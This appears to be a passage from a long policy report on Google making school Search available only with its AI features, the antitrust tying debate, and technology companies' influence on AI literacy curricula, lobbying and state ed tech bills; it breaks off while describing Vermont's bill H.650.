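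Google has long paid to be the default option in search, its main business. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that it held an illegal monopoly in internet search. Gizmodo reported that Google had about 90% of the market because of agreements that made it the default search engine on phones and web browsers. The court later banned exclusive search deals but let Google keep its Chrome browser and Android phone software. Google could also keep making default agreements worth billions of dollars a year, according to the Office of Rep. Jayapal's *Monopoly Busters Caucus Chairs Call Google Monopolization Remedies* (2025), a statement by critics of the ruling.

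In schools, Google does not have to pay anyone for this position. It makes the software and chooses the starting settings itself.

### August 2026: Gemini on

Google at first limited Gemini in Classroom, the version of its AI built into Google Classroom, to users aged 18 and over, according to an early version of its help page for administrators, *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom*. Google later opened the feature to users of all ages and turned it on by default.

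Districts that had already turned the feature off for under-18s kept it off. But a district that had relied on the age limit and never changed the setting gave its pupils access to Gemini without deciding to.

According to Education Week, Google defended the change by saying that it had announced it in June, which gave schools time to prepare, and that administrators could turn Gemini off at any time. Both points are fair, though the notice period fell largely in the summer holidays. Google also argued that the Gemini tab keeps pupils' work grounded in their course materials, which is a better reason for a school to choose the feature than for Google to choose it on the school's behalf.

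According to Common Sense Media, Google was also introducing a setting that would use saved activity and location data to personalise recommendations unless somebody opted out. The setting would apply to under-18s' school accounts too.

In July, Common Sense Media had already rated two AI features of Google's search engine an "unacceptable risk" to children, Grabenstein (2026) reported in *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds*. AI Overview puts a written summary above the search results, and AI Mode lets the user search by chatting. In the group's tests, the features completed all 180 homework assignments and failed in all five categories of severe harm, one of which was missing signs of suicide risk. The group also said that nobody, including administrators, could turn off the AI in Search.

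Weeks after the August change, New York and Los Angeles announced one-year moratoriums on pupils' use of generative AI. On 28 October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, opened an inquiry and asked Google to explain its research, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools* (Keith, 2026).

### November 2026: everything off, including Search

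Google changed course on 3 November, when its head of education, Phillips (2026), announced in *Designing responsible AI for learning* that four products would be "entirely off" for K-12 student accounts until administrators turned them on. They were Gemini, Gemini in Classroom, the research tool Gemini Notebook and Google Search.

Phillips did not mention in the post that Search would come only with AI, but he explained this to reporters. He told a briefing that a school that wanted AI off had "the choice to not have Search on at all", according to LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026). He told the New York Times that "Search and AI are deeply integrated", and that pupils in schools that banned AI would see a message that Search was unavailable.

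The new default keeps Gemini away from pupils unless their district acts. It has almost the opposite effect for Search, because few schools can ignore losing a search engine that pupils use every day. Most administrators will therefore have to do something, and the easiest thing is to turn Search on with its AI. Google could then point out that each district had chosen AI for itself, which it could not do in August.

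LA School Report says the change will start in January 2027 and Rogelberg says "early next year", but Google had not set a date, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Put Search and Gemini Behind School Admin Controls* (2026). Phillips promised schools more details in the months before the change.

### What a district can switch off

Google has clarified that a school can turn off Gemini and Gemini Notebook and still have Search. The school cannot, however, remove the AI inside Search. Some early reports made the link sound broader than it is. CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026), for example, reported earlier on the day of Google's clarification that schools would lose Search if they declined tools such as Notebook.

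A district that turns Search on will have two modes to choose from, according to Ross (2026), in *How Will Google’s New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?*, which draws on press reports:

- **Standard AI search**, with AI Overviews and open-ended chat.
- **Guided Learning**, which replaces the open-ended chat with step-by-step coaching.

Guided Learning starts when Google's systems detect certain requests for homework help. If a pupil pastes in a hard physics problem or asks for a book report, Search gives prompts for working through it instead of the answer, according to *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026). It is less clear what a pupil in this mode will see after asking an ordinary factual question. Google planned to test the feature in selected US schools from late November, so some districts may have to choose a mode before seeing much evidence of how it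 works.

| Service | Setting until a district acts | What a district can do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Gemini Notebook | Off | Leave off and still use Search | LA School Report |
| Gemini in Classroom | Off | Turn on or off | Schwartz; Google |
| Google Search | Off | Turn on, but only with AI | LA School Report |
| Open-ended AI chat in Search | Off with Search | Replace with Guided Learning | Ross |
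| Classroom, Docs, Sheets, Drive | Not affected | Keep using without AI or Search | Ross |

The policy covers only accounts that schools manage. A pupil with a phone and a personal account can still use Google's AI at lunch.

The new switch also lets districts block Search completely. Previously, turning off the Search service only stopped pupils from using it with their school accounts. According to Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users*, they could still search and get AI Overviews, much like someone who had not signed in. Google can therefore reasonably describe the change as "more choice, not less", but districts did not get the option that many of them wanted, a search engine without generative AI.

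### Workarounds

The Los Angeles school district found its own way to get that option. It had disabled AI Mode on pupils' devices at the start of the school year. On Friday 13 November, parents from the campaign group Schools Beyond Screens LA spoke at a meeting of the school board's AI committee. By the following Monday, AI Overview had also disappeared from the district's devices, according to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026).

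The district did not announce the suspension. Campaigners asked parents for videos of their children's laptop screens to check what had changed, and the district then confirmed the change. It called the suspension temporary and gave no technical details, but Bonggolto (2026) reported in *LAUSD blocks Google AI Overviews for students over privacy and accuracy concerns* that the district had used another company's filter. Jack Kelanic, the district's chief information officer, told the committee that Los Angeles was not bound to Google's products if they no longer suited its priorities.

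Fairfax County in Virginia and other districts developed a plug-in that removes the AI summaries from pupils' search results. Such tools cost less than changing suppliers, but they could stop working if Google changes the layout of its results page, which it can do at any time. A district would also have to turn Search on, and so formally accept the AI, before it could filter the AI out. Google does not appear to have said whether it will allow such filters.

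Other districts are considering different search engines, and some are considering dropping Google altogether unless it offers a permanent way to avoid AI. Changing search engines is far easier, because pupils can open another one on a Chromebook and teachers can keep Classroom and Docs. But Ross points out that districts would need to check whether the alternatives have their own AI features, protect privacy and work with school systems.

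The policy could therefore drive away some of the users Google hoped to keep. José Antonio Bowen, a consultant on classroom technology and former college president, told Rogelberg that Google seemed to be "streamlining and integrating AI", surely to reduce its own costs. He thought this might work elsewhere, but learning requires effort and many teachers are encouraged to use AI sparingly. Kelly Gonez, a Los Angeles school board member, believed instead that Google designed the policy to punish districts for their bans. She told the committee that "the timing is not coincidental", according to Merod. The order of events fits her suspicion, but it also fits the possibility that Google was responding to complaints about the August default and did not want to maintain a separate search engine for schools.

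### Congress and the parents' lawsuit

Politicians quickly criticized the policy. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused Google of using "monopoly power to force AI into our public schools". Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts said the policy put schools in an "impossible position", according to CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy* (2026).

Charles (2026) reports in *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation* that on 1 December nearly 40 members of Congress asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Google. House Democrats Becca Balint, Greg Casar and Pramila Jayapal led the group. They argued in their letter that Google was using its dominance in search to "leap-frog the many other competitors" in AI tutoring by pushing Guided Learning onto millions of pupils' computers.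 They also objected that Google was still refining the feature, and so was treating pupils as "guinea pigs" at taxpayers' expense.

The same day, parents from eight states filed a class action in a federal court in Marshall, Texas, against Google, its parent company Alphabet and its AI laboratory DeepMind. They asked for no damages, only an order to "eliminate" Gemini from Google's education products, according to ABC News. In a summary that concentrates on safety, their lawyers accuse Google of knowingly distributing defective AI products that harm pupils' minds, education and privacy, and of using its monopoly position in education to coerce schools into accepting them. They also argue that Google's motives included creating lifelong customers, a claim that echoes its internal documents about future users.

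Google replied that it builds tools to support learning and "not maximize screen time or engagement", and that schools control the technology in their classrooms. It also said it works with medical experts to test its AI models before release (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘America’s youth are now nothing more than a business opportunity’*). It promised to review the parents' claims. The policy had not changed by 2 December.

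Some critics object only to the link between Search and AI. A version of Search without AI would satisfy many of them, and districts that like Gemini could keep it. The parents go further and want an order that would remove Gemini even from districts that chose it deliberately, such as Miami-Dade.

### Is it illegal tying?

Tying means supplying one product only to customers who also take another. Here the first product would be Google Search and the second the generative AI inside it. A company may often sell things together, as carmakers do with cars and tyres. To show that a tie breaks US competition law, a challenger generally has to establish four things:

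1. The seller has market power in the first product.
2. The two products are separate.
3. The seller makes customers take the second to get the first.
4. The tie harms competition in the market for the second.

#### Market power

The 2024 ruling gives challengers a strong start, because a court has already found that Google has a monopoly in search. The finding is not final, since two senior House Democrats listed an appeal among the Justice Department's pending cases in February (Raskin and Nadler, 2026). The finding also concerns the general public's searches, and Google could argue that schools can change search engines more easily than consumers because one administrator can make the change for everyone.

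Google's lead in laptops and classroom software does not create its link between search and AI, because Google is not threatening to withhold Chromebooks, Classroom or Docs from districts that refuse AI. That lead may still make a district reluctant to quarrel with its main supplier.

#### Two products or one

Google's reply about deep integration matters most here. If Search and AI are a single product, there is nothing to tie.

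But courts do not simply accept a seller's description of its own engineering. In *Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde* (1984), the Supreme Court held that whether two things are separate products depends more on whether customers want them separately than on how they work together. Some customers clearly want search without the AI, since Los Angeles and Fairfax removed it themselves. Google also ran a search engine without AI summaries for more than twenty years.

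The Los Angeles filter, which TechSpot's *Google says AI can't be separated from Search* (2026) treats as a rebuttal of Google's claim, rebuts it only in part. The filter shows that a results page remains usable without the summary, but it may just hide text that Google's systems still produce. Google might also mean that AI now helps to interpret queries and rank results, which no filter would change. Schools, however, mostly object to the summaries and the chat, which Google can evidently change for pupils, since it plans to replace open-ended chat with Guided Learning. Google has not publicly explained why it could not offer a third mode with neither, so "deeply integrated" seems to describe its preferred design more than a technical limit.

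#### Coercion

A district that refuses AI in Search loses Search, which nearly meets the standard definition of coercion. Google can answer that pupils may use a competitor's search engine, that schools can refuse Gemini itself, and that AI Overviews were already part of Search before November, so a district that turns Search on gets roughly what it had before.

The answer is weaker for a district that bans AI. Until November, such a district could leave Search unchanged while it wrote its policy. Under the new rules, it must either approve an AI product for pupils or take away their usual search engine. How much pressure this creates will depend on how good the alternatives are and whether Google tolerates filters.

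#### Harm to competition

Harm to competition is the hardest element to prove. Harm to pupils, such as from a search engine that does their homework, could support the parents' claims about defective products, but competition law is concerned with harm to the market. The lawmakers' letter gives a plausible account of how that could happen. If every pupil gets a free tutor inside Search, a district has less reason to pay another company for one, even a better one, and competitors might eventually leave the market.

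Nobody has yet shown that this is happening. The policy has not taken effect, and competitors such as OpenAI and Microsoft have plenty of money. The policy could even increase competition in search if enough districts switch to another engine.

Google could also defend integration as an improvement. In 2001, a federal appeals court considered a similar dispute over Microsoft's decision to build a web browser into Windows. The court declined to treat such a tie as automatically illegal, and held that courts should weigh its benefits against its harm to competition. Under that approach, evidence that Guided Learning helps pupils would support Google's defence. The defence would be weaker if Google could cheaply offer schools a search page without AI, because schools could then have the benefits of Guided Learning without the tie.

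## Campaigns for AI literacy in the curriculum

Default settings affect which tools pupils encounter. Technology companies also try to influence what pupils study, mainly by funding nonprofits, supporting the groups that define AI literacy and giving teachers free courses. They used similar methods in the 2010s to get computer science into schools, and enough time has passed to compare that campaign's promises with what happened.

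### The campaign for coding

Companies had promoted new school subjects before AI literacy. In the early 1980s, Steve Jobs ran a campaign called "Kids Can't Wait" for a tax break on computers donated to schools. California passed one, Apple gave a computer to nearly every school in the state, and schools began teaching "computer literacy", according to Fresh Air's *Understanding the tech giants' oversized influence in American schools* (2026), an interview with Natasha Singer about her book *Coding Kids*.

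Around 2011, technology executives began to say that they couldn't hire enough engineers and that schools were to blame. Two years later, the new nonprofit Code.org released a video, *What Most Schools Don't Teach*, starring Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and the musician will.i.am. Its founders, the twin brothers Hadi and Ali Partovi, had studied computer science at Harvard and invested in Facebook and Dropbox. In *Natasha Singer Details Tech’s Grip on Public Schools* (Hendrix, 2026), Singer says the brothers wanted other children to have the same opportunity, but also saw companies competing for programmers and wanted there to be more programmers. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the Ballmer Group, the philanthropy of a former Microsoft chief executive, have backed Code.org with nearly $60 million, according to GeekWire's *Solidifying its shift to AI education, Code.org rebrands as CodeAI*.

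The campaign promised children well-paid, influential jobs and employers the engineers they lacked. It succeeded politically, since dozens of states passed laws to promote computer science. More pupils took the subject, and more students chose it as their college major. Then AI began to write code, technology companies laid off tens of thousands of people, and computer science graduates struggled to find work. *Big Tech Told Kids to Code. The Jobs Didn't Follow*, by theodp, quotes a podcast in which Singer called their reduced prospects "a stunning breakdown in the promise" that executives had made.

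A pupil who started coding at 14 in 2016 would have left college in about 2024, when chatbots could already do much of a beginner's work. The lessons still have value, because learning to break a problem into steps is useful in many jobs. Singer also thinks the campaign gave banks, drug companies and retailers more technologists to hire. She is less sure that it helped the large technology companies with hiring, since they still tend to recruit from elite universities. She thinks these companies mainly gained goodwill, though by 2026 she was describing parents who did not trust the companies to protect children from AI.

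### From Code.org to CodeAI

When Microsoft announced its $4 billion Elevate pledge in July 2025, its president, Brad Smith, said it was time to "switch hats" from coding to AI. He said the previous 12 years had been about the Hour of Code, Code.org's annual event for beginners, but the future involved "the Hour of AI", according to Slashdot's *'Hour of Code' Announces It's Now Evolving Into 'Hour of AI'*. Code.org announced the event's new name about a month later. Microsoft, one of Code.org's main donors, had used the name first, although this does not show who thought of it.

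The whole organisation became CodeAI on 2 June 2026. Its chief executive, Karim Meghji, said the new name reflected work it had been doing for years (Langreo, 2026, *Momentum Builds to Expand Coding Education to Learning About AI*). CodeAI still teaches coding, and Meghji wants pupils to train AI models themselves and see how different inputs change the results.

CodeAI is less careful with its main statistic. Its website says that 84% of students use AI and "only 16% are taught to understand it". But in CodeAI's *New Data* (2026), the press release for its new name, the 16% is the share of high school leaders who say that all their students are learning about AI. A school that taught half its students about AI would not count toward the 16%, so the share of students who learn something about it is probably well above that.

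CodeAI wants states to require a course in "digital science", its term for AI, computer science and data science, for a high school diploma, and it offers legislators model wording for such laws. It says it has supported policies in all 50 states, but by its own count only 14 required AI or computer science for graduation as of June 2026, and only four had formal standards for AI education. Its appeal to donors is as urgent as Jobs's campaign was. It argues that the rules on AI in education are being written now and that "in five years, those defaults will be locked in."

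CodeAI has since moved closer to both the industry and government. It announced a partnership with OpenAI in August 2026, and in October it added Katie Jenner, Indiana's secretary of education, to its board. Jenner could bring a public official's judgement to the organisation, but she also now helps govern a nonprofit that lobbies states on the curriculum and takes money from companies that sell AI to schools.

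Some teachers who had used Code.org's lessons for years disliked the change. In *CodeAI Branding*, a discussion on the organisation's forum, Bram wrote that if the organisation had seen teachers as a community of practice, "it would have asked us first". A CodeAI manager replied that it had talked to many teachers and had never aimed "to produce enthusiastic users". The few teachers who posted may not be typical, but one of their objections concerns what pupils should learn. Jason Healy, whom Bram quoted from another forum, argued that beginners who cannot program have no basis for judging whether an AI's code is reasonable. Meghji agrees that pupils need to understand code to judge it, but the two differ on how early AI should enter the course.

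### An international framework

CodeAI also helps to define AI literacy outside the United States. In 2023 it co-founded TeachAI, a coalition on AI in schools, with partners including the testing organisation ETS, Khan Academy and ISTE, the teachers' organisation that later became Google's training partner. It then supported the OECD and the European Commission in writing an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the May 2025 draft, according to the OECD and European Commission's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026). The final version came out on 18 June 2026.

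The framework defines AI literacy as the technical knowledge, lasting skills and forward-looking attitudes that people need to succeed in an age of AI, according to *欧盟与经合组织发布中小学人工智能素养框架* (徐, 2026), a report in a Chinese education newspaper. Its four parts are engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. The framework contains 22 competences and addresses fairness, privacy, misinformation and environmental impact throughout, according to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *AILit Framework*.

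This definition is much broader than a course in one company's chatbot, so CodeAI's involvement did not produce a narrow one. But because it is so broad, a school could use a sponsor's product to teach the parts on engaging with AI and creating with it, and spend little time on the rest.

The framework will also feed into the media and AI literacy assessment that the OECD plans for 2029 as part of PISA, its international comparison of 15-year-olds. Governments pay attention to their PISA results, so the assessment could give them a reason to teach whatever it measures. It could also help to correct the balance if it tests whether pupils can judge AI as well as use it. The OECD's *PISA 2029 Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy* says the assessment will examine whether pupils have had the chance to engage "proactively and critically".

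### Two definitions and their lessons

In American debates, two narrower definitions compete:

- **Using AI tools.** The US Labor Department's February 2026 guidelines list writing clear chatbot prompts and checking the answers for accuracy among the foundational skills, according to The Star.
- **Judging AI tools.** The Kapor Center, a nonprofit in Oakland, California, recommends that pupils assess AI's safety risks and examine the industry's power, including which companies profit most.

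The definition of AI literacy matters for funding as well as teaching, since the LIFT AI Act, a bill in Congress, would define the term and pay for lessons. Singer told Fresh Air that when she asks companies what they mean by AI literacy, they sometimes say it means learning to use their own chatbot.

CodeAI's AI Makerspace, for example, teaches students to use AI tools. According to CodeAI's *The Hour of AI*, each high school student takes about an hour to build a web application on a subject they care about, with AI as a "co-creator", and learns how to prompt it. Finishing with a working application may motivate students more than a lecture would. They can also learn about AI's limits if the application fails and they have to find out why.

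In an hour-long lesson from the University of Pennsylvania, distributed by Stanford CRAFT, students audit TikTok's AI Manga filter, which redraws people as comic characters. They receive a prepared set of input and output images and form a hypothesis about how the filter treats different inputs. They then collect and analyse data from the set and decide whether the results show bias or another unintended effect. Students practise scientific reasoning without needing to open an account or write a prompt.

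Washington Park High School, a charter school in Newark, New Jersey, teaches judgement by having pupils examine their own habits. In a class described in The New York Times' *A.I. Literacy Is the New Drivers Ed at This Newark School* (2026), seniors compared times when they had passively scrolled through a feed with times when they had picked the videos or search results themselves. The teachers asked them on a slide, "Are you steering the technology or is it steering you?" Brianna Perez said she went into "passenger mode" when Spotify's AI picked her music. Adrian Farrell felt in charge when he asked a chatbot to check his maths homework. His example shows that the two definitions overlap, because deciding when to use a tool is part of using it well.

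### Who funds the definitions

| Body | Contribution | Funders | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAI | Courses, proposals for state laws, support for the international framework | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the Ballmer Group, among others | CodeAI; GeekWire |
| Computer Science Teachers Association | National learning standards | Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among its biggest donors | The Next Web |
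| Kapor Foundation | Guide to teaching about responsible AI | The foundation and its co-chairs, Mitch Kapor and Freada Kapor Klein | Kapor Foundation |
| University of Pennsylvania | Lessons in auditing AI | First the National Science Foundation, then private foundations | Penn GSE |

The Computer Science Teachers Association has nearly 10,000 members. According to The Next Web, Bryan Twarek, one of its vice presidents, told Singer that industry does not drive curriculum or policy decisions in other subjects, adding, "And we probably shouldn't."

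The association's donors have not stopped it from writing standards that they might find uncomfortable. Its revised standards include a proposed skill of identifying how AI products put some values ahead of others, such as keeping users engaged over giving them accurate answers. Donations could still affect which subjects have well-funded associations to argue for them, even if donors never comment on a draft. Some companies have had a more direct role, with seats on the state committees that set standards for subjects such as computer science, Singer said in Larkin (2026), in *Should parents be wary of Silicon Valley’s influence in schools?*

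Technology wealth also funds lessons that take a critical view of AI. The Kapor Foundation's *Responsible AI Guide* (2024) relied on money from Mitch Kapor, who made his fortune by founding the software company Lotus. A school would find few materials with no connection to such wealth. But a foundation that doesn't sell chatbots to schools has less to lose if pupils decide not to use one.

### Courses that companies write

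Companies have also written courses for pupils. Apple and Microsoft each offer a curriculum for Advanced Placement (AP) computer science, a college-level high school subject with an exam set by the nonprofit College Board. Apple's free version teaches Swift, its language for writing iPhone apps. Microsoft's version uses Minecraft Education, which it also sells to schools. Singer contrasts this with AP biology, which has no Pfizer-branded course.

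The common exam limits how much a company can change such a course, and a student who learns about loops in Swift can use the idea in other programming languages. But the examples and software still promote the sponsor. AI is likely to become more prominent in these courses. The College Board said in 2026 that it would redesign AP Computer Science Principles so that students could learn AI concepts "and apply them immediately".

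Some company courses are more closely tied to the company that produced them. Samsung's *AI Curriculum Course Syllabus* includes a lesson that students can do only if they already have a project for Samsung's Solve for Tomorrow contest. Another lesson uses Claude, and teachers are told to check beforehand that student accounts are active. Anthropic bars under-18s from Claude, so most high school students could not have an account without breaking its rules.

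A better-tested example is Be Internet Awesome, a set of online safety games that Google introduced in 2017 and more than 100 million children have tried. In a randomised trial of more than 1,000 pupils in fourth to sixth grade, those given the lessons learned more about dangers such as catfishing (using a false identity online) and about how to respond to mean behaviour. But the lessons did not reduce cyberbullying or improve the pupils' kindness or privacy practices, according to The Star.

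The study suggests that AI literacy teaching may help pupils explain a risk without changing how they act. Even a pupil who did everything right could not control what data companies collect. In 2019, two years after launching the lessons, Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle regulators' allegations that YouTube had illegally collected children's data.

### Technology civics

Some teachers prefer a wider subject called technology civics. Alicia Streight, who teaches maths at a middle school in Oakland, holds a weekly class where pupils examine inventions from TikTok and ChatGPT to meat substitutes. They ask who built each one, who profits from it and how it will affect them in ten years. The Civics of Technology project offers free lessons of this kind, including one where pupils walk around a display of quotations and discuss critical views of technology.

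These questions will stay relevant as chatbots change, and a school can teach them without buying anything. They also suit the parents Singer described to PBS, who want their children to learn how technology works and what its drawbacks are, but not through lessons centred on the industry's products. The approach is weaker on technical knowledge. A pupil may learn who profits from ChatGPT without learning why it produces false statements, so technology civics probably works better alongside computer science than in place of it. There also appears to be no controlled study of whether the approach changes pupils' behaviour.

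### Can schools keep pace without industry?

Smith defends corporate philanthropy on the grounds that schools were too slow to adopt modern subjects, an argument that applies most directly to the curriculum. He asked Singer to imagine where computer science would be without the industry's help. Meghji makes a related argument about AI. He told Langreo that schools have given pupils the keys to a car without teaching them how it works or the rules of the road, and should not be surprised by accidents.

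Most pupils already use AI, so waiting several years for a perfect curriculum has drawbacks. Companies also know their own systems better than any school does, but technical knowledge does not make them good judges of which subjects matter most. Singer thinks schools neglected data science, which teaches pupils to analyse data and spot misleading statistics, partly because no trillion-dollar company was campaigning for it. Smith agreed that schools should teach all the new subjects, and CodeAI has since added data science to its mission. The industry was also a poor guide to the job market for programmers, even though it was doing much of the hiring.

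Universities and teachers can also produce current lessons, but on a much smaller scale. In autumn 2024, about 90 students at Washington Park tried roughly ten hours of AI lessons from Stanford, taught by a teacher who had helped develop them, according to Stanford (2025). By comparison, CodeAI counts more than 33 million participants in the Hour of AI. Independent projects also have less secure funding. The National Science Foundation grant for the University of Pennsylvania's auditing lessons ended early, and the project had to turn to the Spencer Foundation and other private donors for temporary support, according to Penn GSE.

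## Lobbying in Congress and the states

Technology companies want the government to pay for more lessons in AI, which would make the lessons less dependent on private donors. Several have endorsed a bill in Congress that would create federal grants. In the states, a trade association for the ed tech industry spent the spring of 2026 trying to stop laws to vet or restrict the technology schools use. Support for the grants is easy to trace because companies announce it, but evidence of opposition to limits is scattered through testimony, letters and successive drafts of bills.

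### The executive order

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14277, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (White House, 2025). The order made it federal policy to promote AI literacy, train educators in AI and introduce children to the technology early. It also created a task force of senior officials and directed agencies to seek partnerships with "leading AI industry organizations", universities and nonprofits to produce online lessons for K-12 pupils.

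The order tried to steer existing grants towards AI and provided no new money. The Department of Education had 90 days to issue guidance on using federal funds for AI, including AI-based teaching materials and tutoring. Those funds include formula grants, which go out automatically each year, so a district could buy AI products without raising any money of its own. The department also had 120 days to start giving AI priority in competitive grants for teacher training. If the total budget stays the same, a grant for AI training leaves less money for other things, such as training in how to teach reading.

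### The White House pledge

The order also directed the task force to use "industry commitments", and the White House began collecting them two months later. The pledge, as quoted in the White House's *60+ Organizations Sign White House Pledge to Support America's Youth* (2025), commits signatories to make resources available to young people and teachers over four years, in the form of money, teaching materials, technology, training or "technical expertise and mentorship". The wording sets no minimum, so a small contribution, such as sending an engineer to help at a school coding club, could fulfil the pledge.

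More than 65 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, initially signed the White House pledge to support AI education, according to THE Journal's *More than 60 Organizations Sign White House Pledge to Support AI Education* (2025). By 8 September 2025, the list in the White House's *Pledge to America's Youth* (2025) had grown to about 200 names, including Anthropic, but the count is unreliable because Google is missing from the list.

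Some signatories later described their contributions in statements collected in the White House's *Major Organizations Commit to Supporting AI Education* (2025). The chipmaker Nvidia announced a commitment "valued at $25 million" over five years, and Meta promised more than $20 million. Anthropic offered $1 million over three years for K-12 education in AI and cybersecurity. Microsoft promised every K-12 student free Copilot for the academic year. OpenAI promised to certify 10 million workers by 2030, partly in the use of its own tools, but its statement contained nothing specifically for schools.

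Other statements read more like advertising. HP recommended its own workstations to schools. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers, offered to support the White House's planned "media and PR coverage on the importance of AI literacy" and to help arrange visits by senior officials. The pledge seems to have been mainly an exchange of endorsements. Companies got official approval for products they were already promoting, and the administration got an education programme that cost it very little.

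### The LIFT AI Act

A later president could revoke the order, and the pledge does not bind anyone to a particular gift. The Literacy in Future Technologies Artificial Intelligence Act, or LIFT AI Act, would put support for AI literacy into law. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced the Senate version on 28 April 2026. Its preamble repeats the opening sentence of Trump's order.

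Under the U.S. Senate's *LIFT AI Act*, the director of the National Science Foundation could award grants to universities and nonprofits through a competition judged on merit. Technology companies could not apply unless they were nonprofits. The grants would support research to develop AI literacy curricula, teaching materials, teacher training and ways to assess what pupils had learned. Recipients could spend the money on:

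- curricula built around projects
- courses and mentoring for teachers, principals and education officials
- tools for testing AI literacy
- hands-on learning tools
- adding AI, including its responsible use, to existing lessons

A final clause allows any other activity that the director considers appropriate.

The bill does not specify a funding amount. Under its terms, the director "may" make awards and may make them through existing programmes, so Congress could pass the act without increasing the foundation's budget.

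The bill defines AI literacy as having the age-appropriate knowledge and ability to use AI effectively, interpret its output critically, solve problems "in an AI-enabled world" and reduce potential risks. 404 Media's *OpenAI, Google, and Microsoft Back Bill to Fund 'AI Literacy' in Schools* describes the bill as defining AI literacy "as using AI". This is only partly fair, because learning to catch a chatbot's mistakes would also fit the definition. But the definition does not mention knowing who profits from AI or deciding when not to use it.

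Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and HP endorsed the Senate bill, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff, Rounds Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Bolster Artificial Intelligence Literacy* (2026). Two trade groups, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), also endorsed it, as did the AFT, whose Academy depends on money from two of the four companies. Anthropic was not among the listed endorsers.

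Representatives Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, and Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, introduced the slightly older House version on 26 September 2025, according to Bill Sponsor's *H. R. 5584* (2025). The House Science Committee's *H.R. 5584, LIFT AI Act* (2026) lists Google, the Information Technology Industry Council and SeedAI as endorsers. The committee's record of its session shows that it approved the bill by 34 votes to 1, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) dates the session to 25 June 2026.

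Neither chamber appears to have held a final vote by early December, and the bill will expire if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. An earlier LIFT AI Act also expired. It cleared a House committee by voice vote in September 2024 but went no further, according to FastDemocracy's *LIFT AI Act* (2024).

At the same session in June 2026, the House Science Committee voted 33 to 0 for the NSF AI Education Act, a wider bill that covers scholarships, fellowships and professional development for students, teachers and workers. The committee's *H.R. 5351, NSF AI Education Act of 2025* lists the same three endorsers as the House's LIFT AI Act. Members added workshops to identify gaps in research on how classroom AI affects children, and rejected an amendment that would have allowed up to eight AI centres at community colleges and technical schools.

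### Would the grants enlarge the companies' market?

If the government paid for more teacher training in AI, it would take over part of what Google, Microsoft and OpenAI now spend to find new users. Teachers trained to plan lessons with a chatbot would need accounts, and so would every pupil in a class learning to write prompts. The companies could therefore benefit from the grants even if they received none.

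The sponsors defend the bill mainly by arguing that pupils need AI skills. Schiff said young people must be equipped "to compete in our modern economy", and Rounds wanted them to start learning early because AI was transforming the workforce. Weingarten of the AFT said the bill would prepare students "not as passive consumers, but as critical thinkers". In these statements, none of the three discusses who would profit, though a bill can both serve pupils and enlarge a market.

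A better defence of the bill is that companies cannot apply, reviewers would judge proposals on merit, and the definition of AI literacy allows lessons that are critical of AI. The National Science Foundation has paid for such lessons before, including the University of Pennsylvania's exercises in auditing AI for bias. But nonprofits that take money from AI companies, such as CodeAI, could still apply, and the bill does not require the lessons to work with more than one company's product. Requiring this would answer much of the objection without reducing what pupils learn.

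### The state bills

While Congress considered ways to promote AI in schools, many state legislatures were trying to reduce the use of technology there. Axios' *Classrooms lean into analog learning in the AI era* (2026) counted at least 16 states with bills to limit it. Klein's *Welcome to the 'Funky' Politics of the Tech in Schools Debate* (2026) counted at least 17, including states with bills to let parents opt out of digital lessons or to study the effects of ed tech. By July, Iowa, Utah, Tennessee and Alabama had passed laws, according to Route Fifty's *States move to limit classroom screen time* (2026).

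The bills divided both parties. In March 2026 the first lady, Melania Trump, described a future robot teacher called Plato that would be "always patient, always available". Klein notes that Plato would probably be illegal in Utah, a heavily Republican state that had just barred schools from using AI to grade pupils' work. Moms for Liberty, a conservative parents' group, signed the White House pledge, but a founding member of one of its county chapters sponsored Iowa's limit on digital lessons. Teachers' unions also disagreed. Iowa's largest supported that limit, while Vermont's opposed letting parents opt out, because teachers would have to prepare two versions of every assignment.

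Some bills concerned vendors as well as screen time. *Screen Time Concerns Lead to Backlash Against Edtech Vetting Process* (Coffey, 2026) reports that schools often rely on a company's own data to judge whether its product is safe and effective. Kim Whitman, who helps lead the campaign group Smartphone Free Childhood US, told EdSurge that asking ed tech companies to do the vetting would be "like nicotine companies vetting their own cigarettes". Lawmakers in Vermont, Utah and Rhode Island proposed new rules for software.

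The legislation alarmed the industry. Keith Krueger, head of the Consortium for School Networking, a nonprofit for school technology leaders, told NBC News that it "does keep me up at night". He thought well-meaning lawmakers were moving too fast to consider the consequences. Richard Culatta, whose organisation ISTE+ASCD is Google's training partner, told Klein that tight restrictions would leave pupils with "an 18th-century education in a 21st-century world".

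### One bill from first draft to law

Vermont's bill H.650 has an unusually full public record. Two Democratic representatives, Angela Arsenault and Edye Graning, introduced it in January 2026. The first draft, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to educational technology products* (2026), required ed tech companies to register with the state every year and required state certification before their products could be used in schools.

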